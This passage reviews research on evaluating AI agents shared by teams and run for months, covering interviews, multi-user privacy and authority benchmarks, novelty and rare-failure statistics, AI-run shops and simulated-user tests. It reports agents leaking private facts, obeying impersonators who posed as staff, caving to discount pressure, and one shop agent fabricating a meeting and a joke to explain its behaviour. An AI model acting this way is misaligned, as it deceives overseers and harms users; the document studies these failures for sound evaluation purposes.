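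Users disagreed sharply about the agent's personality. P14's team gave it a name and female pronouns, and P14 trusted it more because it was sociable. P13 had never imagined it would try to be their friend. P2 disliked its emojis and jokes and thought such friendly software would be "bad for society". P1 called the agent a "lifesaver" but refused to see it as a teammate and did not want its praise.

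Participants also disagreed about whether the agent should give personal feedback. P2 considered it a manager's job, and P6 would strongly dislike career feedback from an agent. P10 wanted the agent to challenge people and not be too deferential. P1, a manager, could imagine such feedback being useful when a manager had behaved badly in the chat and nobody dared to mention it. A laboratory study with strangers of equal status would probably miss this reason for wanting criticism from an agent, because the group has no manager.

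A shared agent makes such disagreements harder to resolve. Eight people with personal assistants could each choose a different manner, but everyone in a group chat sees the same emoji. Suppose four of the engineers rate the agent's jokes 5 out of 5 and the other four rate them 1. The average is 3, the same as if all eight were indifferent. Researchers should therefore report the spread of ratings, preferably within each team, because two teams with opposite tastes could use different settings.

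### Permission for private messages

P2 complained about private messages from the agent and could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive them. The design was supposed to prevent this by letting the agent message only a list of people who had consented.

The administrator may have added the whole team to the list without asking everyone, or explained it badly, or P2 may have agreed and forgotten. Qadri and colleagues do not establish which happened, but they note that the safeguard depends on how an administrator communicates and sets up the list. Software that checks the list for a name cannot easily verify that the person wanted to be on it.

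Consent to the agent as a whole raised a similar issue. Every team member had signed an agreement, yet P13 felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". A signature may be weak evidence of consent if the rest of the team, or its manager, has already decided to use the agent.

In most laboratory studies, each person agrees separately, shortly before the session, and can leave without affecting their job. One person does not normally set permissions for seven others, and participants do not have months to forget what they agreed to. A laboratory test could confirm that the list blocks everyone not on it and still miss the failure P2 described. A deployed system needs a second check, such as asking each person directly before the agent's first private message.

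### What 17 interviews can establish

One credible account is enough to establish that an agent can share an unfinished poster or tag the wrong executive, but not how often such mistakes happen. If one in a thousand of Team Agent's 11,000 responses was a serious mistake, there were about 11, and if one in ten was, there were about 1,100. The interviews are compatible with either number. Several of the most striking stories also come from very few people. P4, for example, told the stories about both the poster and the silent colleagues.

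The researchers chose the 17 interviewees for variety, so the balance of praise and criticism among them does not show the balance among all users. The study covers only teams that had adopted the agent, all at one technology company where people are unusually willing to try new AI tools. Teams that refused it might have had stronger objections, and people outside the technology industry might have had different ones.

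Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper. Researchers who had not designed the agent conducted the interviews and controlled recruitment, analysis and the paper's framing. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations before reviewing the finished text. This separation is reasonable, and the paper contains plenty of criticism, but the developers, researchers and interviewees all work for the company that built the agent.

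The evidence also consists of what people remembered and chose to tell. The study did not count messages and had no comparison group, so even if P7's team is chatting less, the agent may not be the reason. Four interviewees had used the agent for only a week and another four for a month. A single interview cannot show whether a complaint from the first week reflects a lasting fault or an early surprise. The developers also kept changing the agent during the deployment, so people who joined at different times may have used somewhat different versions.

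These limits weaken some of the study's findings more than others. It is fairly certain that the false corrections happened, because comments in a document are visible to everyone and more than one interviewee described the resulting clutter. The claim that the agent made people less candid is plausible but less certain, because it is about a cause and is supported by a few people's impressions.

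### More messages in a group chat

*GCAgent* (Meng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents in group chats on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. People create or choose an agent and call on it with an "@" tag. The deployment was much larger than the one in the Google study and measured something different. The agents ran for more than 350 days. Unlike the Google study, the company compared chats with and without agents, using an A/B test, an online experiment in which different users or groups get different versions of a product.

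| Measure | Change with agents |
|---|---|
| Number of messages | +28.80% |
| Number of people reading messages | +11.07% |
| New groups created | +6.27% |
| Group activity | +4.02% |

Meng and colleagues conclude that the agents revived quiet groups. But they do not report how many groups took part, how long the comparison lasted, or whether the company assigned the agents to people or to whole groups. They also do not say whether the message count includes the agents' own messages.

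This last omission matters because calls to the agent could account for the whole increase in messages. Suppose a group would have 100 messages without an agent and 128.8 with one. If each call consists of one message from a person and one reply, 14.4 calls would add the extra 28.8 messages, and the group's members would have written no more to each other than before. The rise in readership suggests that more people were looking at the chats, but it does not show that they were talking to each other.

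*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) shows why researchers should count replies between people separately from replies by AI. In an experiment with online discussions, 63% of participants who posted received no reply when only people took part. This fell to 27% with generic AI participants and to 21% with AI participants that had a persona. But replies between people fell from 0.48 per participant to 0.35 with the generic AI, and stayed about the same, at 0.50, with the persona AI. If researchers had counted only total replies, the generic AI would have looked like an improvement and they would have missed the drop in replies between people.

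Message volume is a sensible measure for Xiaohongshu if the goal is to keep people chatting. About 97% of the agents are for entertainment or companionship, and 65% of weekly users are minors. The few practical agents, such as a "Group Leader's Secretary", are much less popular. The two that reached the top 20 had a next-day return rate of 9%, compared with 25% for entertainment agents. A low return rate does not necessarily mean that a practical agent failed, because someone whose question has been answered has no reason to come back the next day.

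At work, a rise or fall in message volume is hard to interpret. When Team Agent found P5's design document, it probably saved several messages. Its frequent posts, which P11 said made the team chat lose focus, would have raised the count. If the agent makes an unwanted meeting offer and two engineers politely decline, that adds three messages without helping the team. When someone asks for help, it would be more useful to measure how long they wait for an answer that solves the problem, and whether a colleague or the agent provides it.

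### Tests that isolate a single difficulty

The Google interviews do not show what Team Agent did when two people gave it incompatible orders. P14 compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people but did not describe a specific conflict. Yang and colleagues tested how 26 language models handled such conflicts in simulated offices. Most models receive all their users' messages through a single "user" role, so the researchers labeled each message with the sender's name. The model then had to keep track of who wanted what.

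In one task, a model received requests from several people, such as a chief executive's order to stop developing a product and an engineer's request to continue. The model had to accept the right requests and then carry them out. Even the better models were less accurate when requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when people agreed and 86.8% when they disagreed. GLM-5.3, the strongest model overall, fell less, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

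In two other tasks, the agent had to guard confidential information or arrange a meeting. The researchers reran the same situations with four older models and only one person speaking to the agent. In the meeting task, a single organiser answered from everybody's calendars, so the available times did not change. In the confidentiality task, someone without permission tried to obtain the information, with or without other users present. A higher privacy score means the model revealed less.

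| Model | Meetings arranged, all participants speak | Meetings arranged, one organiser speaks | Privacy score, others present | Privacy score, intruder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 89.7% | 78.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 94.4% | 100.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 76.9% | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 90.3% | 96.9 | 88.5 |

All four models arranged far more meetings when they dealt with a single organiser than with several colleagues. Since the calendars were the same, finding a free time cannot have been the main difficulty. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to track several people separately, although a single simulated organiser may also be more consistent than several simulated colleagues. Testing a scheduling agent with one user may therefore overstate how well it will work for a team.

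In the confidentiality tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed less when it was alone with the intruder, while the other three models revealed more. Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users helped remind these three of the rules. But all four models served authorised people better when nobody else was present. GPT-5.2 got a perfect privacy score when others were present, but it failed to serve many people who were entitled to an answer, so a privacy score means little without a measure of usefulness.

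Ruzzetti and colleagues gave models the same workplace conversation and private background, and varied only whether one person or the whole group would see the reply. With the group as the audience, the share of replies that leaked private information rose from 14.22% to 26.71% for GPT-5.5 and from 9.88% to 23.46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, leaked slightly less in groups. The agent in this benchmark speaks for one employee rather than a team, but the problem of a mixed audience is the same. These results do not necessarily conflict with those Yang and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, because the agents in that study could answer each person separately.

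Authority is difficult to test because job titles don't reliably indicate it. Yang and colleagues reran the instruction task with authority based on who owned the work, and often gave the most authority to someone with a junior title. Three of the four models followed the stated authority as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 percentage points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. Such a model might let a vice-president overrule the junior engineer responsible for the billing code.

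According to Anthropic's *Agent identity*, Claude Tag gives everyone in a channel the same capabilities, and what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that borrowing one user's permissions no longer works when an agent keeps acting after that person has logged off. Giving everyone the same capabilities is predictable, but it does not settle conflicts. Anyone in a channel can also correct the agent's notes, so an intern can replace an instruction that the team lead saved yesterday. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that records in the tools Claude uses name Claude's account and not the person who asked, so finding out who was responsible requires a second log. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which 20 AI researchers tried to make live agents fail, found that agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners.

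Giving each person a separate agent reduces leaks but also makes the agents less useful. Gupta and colleagues compared one shared agent with a set of personal agents that had to ask each other for information. Across eight models, the shared agent passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should not have used, compared with 19.0% for the personal agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the leak rate fell from 24.8% to 9.2% with personal agents, but the share of necessary facts gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 53.9%. The leak rates include any fact that leaked in at least one of three runs, so they probably overstate what a colleague would see in a single final answer.

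When the researchers gave personal agents running GPT-5.6 Sol a mix of private and shared memory, the agents gathered more of the facts they needed and sent each other fewer inappropriate ones. But facts also ended up in the shared memory, where people who shouldn't see them could reach them. The share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong person rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

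The benchmarks are this precise because they specify in advance who has authority and which facts are private. In the poster incident, nobody had labelled anything, and P11 said that even engineers sometimes could not tell which information to share widely. The people in the simulated offices are also simulated, and each scenario in *PiSAs* covers a single task, so the benchmarks cannot show whether an agent that properly learns a fact during one job will reveal it in the wrong conversation several weeks later.

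## Agents that run for weeks or months

Suppose the eight engineers enjoy their agent in its first week and mute it in its third month. There are at least four possible reasons:

- novelty wearing off: the agent's jokes and offers were interesting because they were new;
- people learning: the engineers have found out what the agent does badly and no longer want its help;
- memory accumulating: the agent has saved hundreds of notes, some of them wrong or out of date;
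- the makers changing the agent: the supplier has replaced the underlying model or rewritten its instructions.

A researcher who compares the first week with the twelfth and calls the difference a "long-term effect" has combined all of these causes, though each needs a different remedy. Deleting notes helps if bad notes are the problem, and restoring the old model helps if the update is the problem, but neither reduces boredom.

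A new user can help show whether opinions of an agent have shifted because the users changed or because the agent did. If a ninth engineer joins the team in the third month, the agent is new to this person, but its notes and model are the same ones the rest of the team uses. If the newcomer likes the agent and the others no longer do, the others have probably tired of it or learned something about it. If the newcomer is annoyed within a day, the notes or the model are more likely to be at fault, and testing a second copy of the agent without the notes would show which of the two is responsible. One person's taste is weak evidence, and newcomers soon hear what their colleagues think, but a company with forty teams can repeat the comparison often because new people keep joining.

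Several of these changes often happen at once. In *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) followed seven experienced users of AI agents for three months as they took up MalleableSpace, a canvas on which people and agents arrange notes, questions and documents. The participants gradually found different uses for the same elements. At first they also had to carry material from the canvas into their other tools, until a new connection let their other agents use the canvas directly. By the end the users were more practised and the system could do more, so it would have been very hard to tell how much of any gain came from each. The study was exploratory and did not try to measure a gain.

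### A model of novelty

A simple model describes how novelty fades:

effect at week t = L + N × exp(−t/τ)

L is the long-run effect, and N is the extra effect of newness at the start. About 37% of this extra effect is left after τ weeks. Suppose that τ is 2 weeks, and that L = −1 and N = 4 on an invented scale where positive numbers mean the team is better off with the agent.

| Weeks since the agent arrived | Effect |
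|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 |
| 1 | +1.4 |
| 2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −0.9 |

A laboratory session takes place at week zero and measures an effect of +3. An agent with no novelty effect and a lasting benefit of 3 would produce the same result, so a single session cannot separate the lasting benefit (L) from the novelty effect (N), however many teams take part.

Averaging over a longer trial helps less than one might expect. The average over the first four weeks is +0.7, although the agent is already doing harm by the end of the fourth week. The total effect since the agent arrived turns negative only after nearly eight weeks.

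With three equally spaced measurements, a researcher can solve for all three unknowns. The effects at weeks zero, two and four are 3.00, 0.47 and −0.46. The effect falls by 2.53 and then by 0.93, so the second fall is 0.93 ÷ 2.53 = 0.37 times the first. If that ratio holds, the falls add up to 2.53 ÷ (1 − 0.37), or about 4, and the effect settles at 3 − 4 = −1. But the calculation is very sensitive to error. A week-four measurement half a point too high would change the estimated long-run effect from −1 to about zero. A usable estimate needs many more measurements, preferably some from late in the trial, when little novelty is left.

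The model also leaves out the other kinds of change. Suppose that the engineers learn to use the agent better, and that this adds 4 × (1 − exp(−t/2)) to the effect. The gain from learning then exactly offsets the loss of novelty, and the effect stays at +3 throughout. A constant effect may therefore be the result of two large, opposite changes. Now suppose instead that nobody learns anything, but the supplier upgrades the agent's language model in week three, which adds 2 points. The effect at week four is then about +1.5, and a researcher who did not know about the upgrade would probably conclude that the original agent had a modest lasting benefit.

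It is also unclear whether novelty fades with elapsed time or with use. An agent that posts twice a day may stop seeming new much sooner than one that posts twice a month.

### Five weeks with the same agent

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments in which the same teams worked with the same live agent repeatedly. The researchers randomly divided the students in an undergraduate course into 17 teams, and 48 students agreed to the use of their data. Each week, the teams spent about ten minutes working on a problem in a text chat with an AI teammate called "Alex Ivy", which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent was proactive, with its messages triggered by software that monitored the chat, and the platform limited it to about 30% of the turns.

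The researchers randomly assigned each team one of two versions. In nine teams, the "Cognitive Agent" asked what-if questions when everyone agreed too quickly and brought up people whose interests the team had not considered. In eight teams, the "Supportive Agent" invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out remarks the others had overlooked. It could not propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

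After each session, the students filled in a survey and recorded their thoughts aloud. The main analysis covers the first, second, fourth and fifth sessions. Nixon and colleagues left out the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer.

Students adapted their language to the agent from the first session, using more social words in replies to the Supportive Agent than in replies to the Cognitive Agent. The gap did not grow over time. This is the weakest of the main results. When the researchers randomly shuffled the two agent labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times, 9.5% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large (p = .095), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

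Students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from week to week and were higher in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course predicted neither their ratings nor how the ratings changed. They rated the Supportive Agent much less helpful in every session. The study measured the agent's behaviour by how much it wrote, so the result does not show that students could tell good advice from bad.

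Perceived collaboration was the last measure to change. The survey asked whether members had combined different ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent started below the others and finished above them, and only 1.5% of the shuffles produced a crossover as large (p = .015). Positive-emotion words in the students' spoken reflections followed a similar pattern (p = .017). A one-session study would have favored the Cognitive Agent on both helpfulness and collaboration.

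The evidence for the crossover is tentative. Answers to the three survey questions agreed only modestly with one another. Nixon and colleagues also tested the pattern on the same data in which they first noticed it, so they call their tests robustness checks and leave confirmation to a future preregistered study.

Even if the crossover is real, the agent's support may not have caused it. Some students called the Supportive Agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and their teams may have grown closer by putting up with it together. Consistent with this, the teams that found the agent least helpful improved most, with a correlation of 0.64, and Riedl and colleagues had earlier found that teams hearing useless messages in a robotic voice said "we" most often. But the Supportive Agent's teams both disliked their agent more and improved more than the other teams, so the correlation would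 appear whichever explanation was right. A third group of teams, with an agent that was unhelpful and did not try to include anyone, would help to decide between them.

The researchers also changed the agent after the first session. In response to the instructor's feedback, they relaxed the limits on both versions and moved the decision about when to speak from the agent's written instructions to separate software. They argue that this could not bias the comparison because it affected both versions at the same time. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Supportive Agent had been forbidden to discuss the substance of the task, so looser rules may have improved it more than the Cognitive Agent. If so, that alone would move its teams upwards after the first session.

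Memory cannot explain the crossover, because the agent kept no memory of individual students from week to week. Novelty, learning and the revision remain possible explanations. The four analysed sessions total only about 40 minutes of chat. A working team could spend that long with an agent in a morning, so nobody knows whether the crossover would happen at work or, if it did, whether it would take one day or five weeks.

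### Failures too rare for a short study

A short study may estimate the usual effect of an agent well and still miss a serious failure that happens once in several hundred uses. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

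p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

If an agent completes 33 sessions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3/33, or 9%. So a researcher who has watched 33 groups and never seen the agent embarrass anyone can rule out this happening in one session in five, but not in one in twelve.

A deployed agent has far more opportunities to fail than one in a laboratory study. Suppose an agent responds 5,000 times in a few months, less than half as often as Team Agent did, and makes a damaging mistake once in 500 responses. The teams using it will experience about ten such mistakes. In a laboratory study with 33 independent trials, the chance that even one occurs is only 6%, and a 95% chance would require about 1,500 trials.

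The same formula does not directly apply to a deployment, because repeated uses by one team are not independent. The same people, files and settings are present every time. If 20 teams receive 250 responses each and nothing goes wrong, 3/5,000 suggests a failure rate below 0.06%, but only if all 5,000 responses are independent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an example from shops that AI agents ran in several companies' offices. The agents could see only the display names of people who wrote to them on Slack. Some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to approve purchases, so no order went through. In an office where nobody thinks of this trick, the fault stays hidden even after 25,000 messages.

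If a failure depends entirely on the team, the number of trials is the number of teams. Finding no failures in 20 teams is then compatible with a fault that affects up to about 3/20, or 15%, of all teams. Most failures probably depend only partly on the team. Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per team and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike a team's responses are. With m = 250 and ρ = 0.05, the 5,000 responses are equivalent to about 370 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.8%.

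Some failures also take time to develop, such as those that occur only after an agent has accumulated 600 notes or argued with a supplier for three weeks. An agent that starts every session afresh never reaches these conditions. A month-long run may count as a single trial for such a failure.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has studied agents running a small business both in simulation and in working offices. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each task is simple, but the agent has to keep doing all of them sensibly for a long time. A later version, *Vending-Bench 2* (Epoch AI), adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, June 2025) reports on a real version, in which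 an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Office shop, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One simulated year | About a month |
| Repeats | Five runs per model | One |
| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic staff, who could write to the agent on Slack |
| Physical work | Simulated | Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge |
| Main result | Money at the end of the year | Money, and anything else that people noticed |

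The simulation is much better for comparing models, because each model can start from the same position and run the business several times. It is less informative about rare breakdowns. Five runs without a breakdown are still compatible with breakdowns in up to 45% of simulated years (by the exact formula, since the approximation 3/n is poor for so few trials).

The office shop lost money. Staff asked for tungsten cubes, half as a joke, and the agent sold them below cost because it quoted prices without checking them. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for them. Because many staff shared one agent, they could cite earlier discounts when bargaining, and the agent let many of them reduce their prices afterwards on that basis.

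The agent had a notebook because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, but keeping notes did not make it learn. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and said it would abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days. A one-hour study would have ended before the discounts returned, so the announcement would have looked like a success.

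On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, and an explanation that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

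### What changed as the shop continued

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six language models had served more than 500 people, and no agent had made a meaningful profit. The August report describes two more problems that seem to depend on the agents running continuously.

An agent can keep following one customer's request when it deals with other customers. After a customer asked one agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed to prioritize these scores over profit. During a "Happy Hour" it sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, gave the buyer ten out of ten on both scores, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion.

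Some agents' language also became more extreme over time, especially when they wrote to each other. When Andon Labs was slow to process refunds, an agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with phrases about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many meaningless tasks. In the worst cases, agents became so preoccupied with the supposed emergency that they stopped using their tools properly. The report says this behaviour "seemingly" grows over time but gives no measurements. Such growth is plausible, because an agent that reads its own excited messages has examples to imitate.

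A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), subtitled *Phase two*, appeared in December 2025. The shop was doing considerably better, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. But a great deal had changed:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7;
- the agent could browse the web, keep customer records and always see what it had paid for its stock;
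- new instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request;
- a second agent, "Seymour Cash", supervised it as chief executive, and a third designed T-shirts and other merchandise;
- the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London.

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes, which is reasonable because a shop that looks up its costs is less likely to sell below them. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. Nobody can verify either judgement from the sales figures, because the company kept altering the system and admits that there is no clear boundary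 between the phases.

The customers had changed too. Staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, and this helped its profits. Novelty had made the agent look worse than it was, because its first customers were unusually keen to cheat it, so N in the model was negative. Novelty usually makes a new product look better. Anthropic noticed that its staff were finding fewer faults and handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, for whom it was still new.

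*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that after six months the shop was doing so well it had become "a bit boring". But the agent still made serious mistakes. In phase two, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and its chief executive were both ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A researcher would be unlikely to include this in a test. Anthropic's conclusion that simulations "only get you so far" is fair, although the company's own staff are hardly typical customers either. Andon Labs says that people at its sites usually try to trick each agent several times a day, so the failure rate there is a poor guide to how often agents would fail in an ordinary office.

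### Memory, new models and very short trials

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses, including a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026 and is run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could read at one time. A one-day test would not have revealed this problem, because all the orders would still have fitted in that text.

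A longer memory would not necessarily stop an agent from treating the results of its own decisions as evidence for them. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lukas Petersson, reports that Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model. When someone asked the new agent to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that sales were highest during those hours. Sales were zero at all other times because the café was closed. A team agent could make the same mistake if it moved every budget discussion to Monday and then justified the schedule by noting that nobody discusses the budget on Fridays.

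The café also shows why switching models in a running business is a poor way to compare them. GPT was much harder to talk into a 99% discount than Gemini had been, but Gemini had run the café during its opening, when press coverage brought in unusual customers. A newer model can also perform worse. According to the same summary, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, after Anthropic had removed part of the training that taught business skills. After such an update, a team would find its agent worse at a job it had done well for months, and might wrongly blame the agent's notes or the team's instructions.

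In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explained how the operating history of a real business can become a repeatable test. The researchers copy the agent with everything it has accumulated, then present the copies with the same event many times. On one of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations, Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. One incident could not show how likely this was, so Andon Labs repeated the request with copies running different models. ZenML reports that Grok 4.3 agreed more than 90% of the time and Gemini about half the time, while Claude Opus and GPT always refused. Every model had the same history, so differences in memory cannot explain these results.

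The company's newest test again uses real money, but it ran for only 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude lost an average of $203 and made 11 sales, and Gemini lost $256 and made one.

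The ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent. A new business pays for its website and advertising before customers arrive, so after 77 hours the most cautious owner will usually be ahead. A three-day trial of team agents could be misleading in the same way. The engineers would notice every unwanted meeting offer immediately, but they might not benefit from a well-kept record of their decisions until someone needed it months later. An agent that said nothing could therefore easily rank first.

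## Simulated users and artificial test settings

A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of an agent cannot give each one to a team for three months. Many developers therefore test agents on simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation. This reverses the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which real users interact with a person imitating the system.

### One customer and one correct outcome

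Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this kind, in which an agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. One of its 115 retail tasks works as follows:

1. The simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent cannot see. She is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".
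2. The agent receives the shop's policy and 15 tools for reading and changing its database of customers, products and orders. It has to find out what Mei wants by talking to her. She sees its messages but not its use of the tools.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64.
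4. A program compares the final database with the correct one. The agent passes only if the return of the bottle is the sole change and its messages contained both amounts.

Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Having a single correct outcome makes scoring fast and objective, but real requests are seldom so complete. Scoring also covers only the outcome, so an agent that returned an item without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

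Because a program plays the customer, the researchers can repeat a task as often as they like. They used this to measure reliability as pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 15 ÷ 28, or 54%.

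In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If the model had the same 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which pass^1 alone doesn't show.

A test of the meeting offer could check the calendar in the same way, but no database records whether the two engineers were glad to get the offer. The tester would have to ask the simulated engineers, and their answers are useful only if they resemble what real people would say.

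### Replacing the simulated customers with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the complete benchmark with people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave them the task instructions. Three people attempted each of the 165 retail and airline tasks. The researchers used the same agent throughout, based on GPT-5.2, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

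Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. The table gives an example of the differences behind each one.

| Part of the index | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Polite words in 15.3% of messages | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Information given | 2.6 names, numbers or other identifiers per message | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty in 7.3% of messages | GPT-4o: 14.6% |
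| Reaction to errors | A change of approach in 8.4% of messages | GPT-4o: 19.1% |
| Task outcomes | The agent succeeds in 63.6% of tasks | Highest of the 31: 77.8% |
| Ratings of the agent | Answers to a survey after the conversation | GPT-5.1 rates the agent more human-like, by 55% of the scale |

For each behaviour, the score is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two values, times 100. For politeness, GPT-4o would get 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. The outcome score falls as the agent's success rates with simulators and with people diverge, and the rating score falls as the simulators' and people's survey answers diverge.

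Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Models released since then may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that they will.

One pair of conversations shows how a simulator makes the agent's job easier. A person returning an air purifier typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, confirmed the exact order and refund method, and finished in three. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Agents succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. They succeeded less often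 with four models specially trained to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not always help. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but expressed too much doubt and showed no more emotion than before. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

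### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher than people did on most aspects of the conversation, including whether it would use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. *GAUGE* (2026) found that simulated users were satisfied with conversations that had failed. Satisfaction also did not track success with a simulator from another provider, so one unusually agreeable model cannot fully explain the result.

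The benchmark's automatic pass or fail grades did not match people's opinions either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. They rated efficiency and other qualities almost the same in the passed and failed conversations.

The two measures clearly capture different things, but this does not prove that the program was wrong and the people were right. A customer cannot see the database and may leave happy after the agent has sent a refund to the wrong card. Later audits have also found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark. A team agent should be evaluated with both measures, because an agent that politely books the engineers' meeting for the wrong week would please them at first but fail the calendar check.

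### Tests in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also replaced simulated customers with people, but looked more closely at who the people were. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

Before involving any people, the researchers kept this agent fixed and changed the simulator. The agent passed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this gap of nearly nine points for an improvement in the agent.

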